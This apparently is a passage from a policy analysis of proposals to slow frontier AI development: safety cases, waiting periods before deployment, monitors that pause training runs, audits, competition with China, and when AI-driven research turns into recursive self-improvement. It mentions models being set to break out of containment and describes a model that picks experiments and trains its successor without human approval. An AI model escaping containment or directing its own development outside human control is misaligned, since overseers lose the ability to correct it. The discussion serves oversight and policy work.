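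OpenAI has proposed using safety cases for this purpose, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company now writes one before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its models much more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he hopes other developers will do the same and accepts that this work slows progress.

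In its first guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding bad behaviour during training, contain the model so that it can't reach outside systems, and monitor what it does. One recommendation is a live monitor that alerts a person and automatically pauses the affected run. This could make pauses much less disruptive, because stopping one run after a few minutes interrupts less training than stopping all of them after a serious incident.

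The guidelines are not yet a strict requirement. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can appear at each level of capability.

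By November, OpenAI had extended its checks to other stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

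If a developer writes a weak safety case and approves it, training can begin at once. A waiting period guarantees some time to look for problems, whatever the developer believes, but it may end before anyone finds them. A developer could use both, requiring a safety case before training and a wait afterwards that ends only if the evidence is good enough.

Altman and Brockman published a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the criteria would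 focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It changes fairly smoothly as models improve, but it is a poor basis for a rule that competitors must share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

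### Fourteen days, or a year or two

Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its AI and that nothing happens during each wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He rightly considers this a generous estimate. If research continues with older models, the six waits delay progress by only about 28 days when m is 1.5.

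The longer wait also falls short of Amodei's own hopes. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal in its current form wouldn't provide that much time. By the simple formula, gaining a year over six generations at an m of 1.5 would take a wait of about six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because waits of that length would overlap. The AI Futures Project has discussed a stricter rule, which would allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

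Amodei replies that 14 days is a small first step and that an agency could extend the legal wait substantially. The power to extend the wait matters more than its starting length. If tests reveal a serious problem on day 50 of a 60-day wait and no one can stop the model from being used on day 60, the wait will mostly have postponed the problem.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, also thinks developers should probably start with a modest slowdown now, so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more later (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lectures, 2026). A company that has already separated its new models from its capability research for 14 days would find it easier to do it for 90.

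This doesn't answer Häggström's moral objection. He argues that a company which might destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same. Anthropic could adopt the 60-day wait tomorrow, or stop developing frontier AI. Amodei would need to show that Anthropic reduces the danger more by staying at the frontier than by leaving, and his confidence that AI can be built safely isn't evidence of that.

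### Rivals that don't wait

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. When Anthropic discussed a slowdown in June, Scientific American pointed out that competing companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at once, with no treaty to oblige them. The companies' conduct since then gives reason to doubt that they would. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint in September, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

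The estimates of lost time help explain why Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait on its own but wants a law to require the 60-day one. At an m of 1.5, a developer with a three-month lead would lose it after about 19 generations if it waited 14 days each time, and after four or five if it waited 60. A law would remove this disadvantage among American companies by making them all wait.

A waiting period wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. Over six generations, a 60-day wait would use up four months of that lead at an m of 1.5 and six months, which could be the whole lead, at an m of 2. Amodei therefore combines his proposal with tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the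 risk from China can be managed.

OpenAI also wants common standards so that the more careful companies don't lose out. Zvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This may be quicker than passing a law, but a voluntary body would have trouble holding a member to a 60-day wait when breaking it could put the member in the lead.

Any such agreement also needs a way to check who is waiting. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That gives the delay some independent support, but it doesn't let anyone verify the dates.

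annawang proposes a simple check for waiting periods. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights that works like a fingerprint. The waiting period would start on that date. If the developer later claimed that a model in use had completed its wait, the auditor could compare the fingerprints. The auditor would still need access to the company's computers to confirm which model was running, which is where embedded evaluators could help.

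Her proposal lets developers keep training a model while earlier versions wait. If training had to stop too, developers would have an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing. Research ideas would also pile up during the stop, and the next model might improve in one large jump that is harder to prepare for. Anthropic's six-week delay has the same drawback, because the company's small-scale research continues while the large run waits.

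### Who can afford the rules

Some critics see these proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker that regulation suited to companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks Amodei says too little about how to control the officials who could halt a model. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just held an $81 billion share offering can easily pay for testing, evaluators and a long wait, while a newcomer would face the same costs with much less money.

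The objection applies more to the testing and audit rules than to the waiting period. Testing has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company. A waiting period mainly causes delay, and its effect on newcomers depends on how the law defines a "significantly" more capable model. If the law compares a new model with the best in the industry, a company that is catching up doesn't have to wait, and the rule slows the leaders. If the law compares it with the company's own previous model, newcomers have to wait after every large improvement, even when the new model is no more dangerous than models already in use.

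Amodei's proposal includes some protection against misuse by officials, who could block a model only through a defined procedure. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched this position. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company had promoted in Congress would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The draft leaked in October, and an Anthropic policy lead then said the company would change that part.

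In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any policy should avoid both dangers. It shouldn't systematically put careful developers at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that is easily misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they prefer preparations that would be worthwhile either way, such as giving the government better information about how far companies have automated AI research.

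### Ordinary research and loss of control

A different objection is that using AI to build better AI is normal and shouldn't be treated as a loss of control. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes this argument on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He separates two kinds of recursion:

- In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more or better versions of it. Railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software.
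- In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

Ball thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify them. He also thinks the companies' spending on computing power limits the loop.

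He supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, and wants large companies to accept outside evaluators, report worrying incidents and undergo audits. But he opposes a ban on weak recursion, because such recursion could produce better medicines and materials, and because developers rely on AI for safety work such as monitoring other agents.

Amodei's waiting period would let developers go on using AI in their research, but only a slightly older model for a while, so it isn't such a ban. Ball's distinction is still a fair challenge to the proposal, because the wait would slow weak recursion even where people direct every step. The argument for accepting that delay is that weak recursion can gradually become strong recursion. If a company lets AI choose a few more experiments each month, there may be no particular day when people lose control, and a rule that applies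 only to strong recursion could take effect too late.

OpenAI also separates the two in its policy. In September, it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that companies shouldn't pursue it unless they could do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That is close to Amodei's view of full RSI. The companies disagree more about what to restrict before full RSI arrives than about full RSI itself.

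Regulators therefore need a way to recognise the dangerous cases. Krystal Jackson works on this at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit with a programme on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the danger depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do.

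Suppose two companies use the same model. At one, the model writes code for experiments that researchers have designed, and the researchers decide what goes into the next model. At the other, the model chooses the experiments, grades the results and starts training its successor, without needing anyone's approval for any of this. A threshold based only on the model's capabilities would apply equally to both companies, and so would a fixed waiting period.

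Fist and colleagues suggest defining a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They would give companies that pass it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Such a threshold could also determine how long a company must wait. A company whose researchers approve each major training decision might wait 14 days, while one that had handed those decisions to AI would have to wait much longer or return them to people first.
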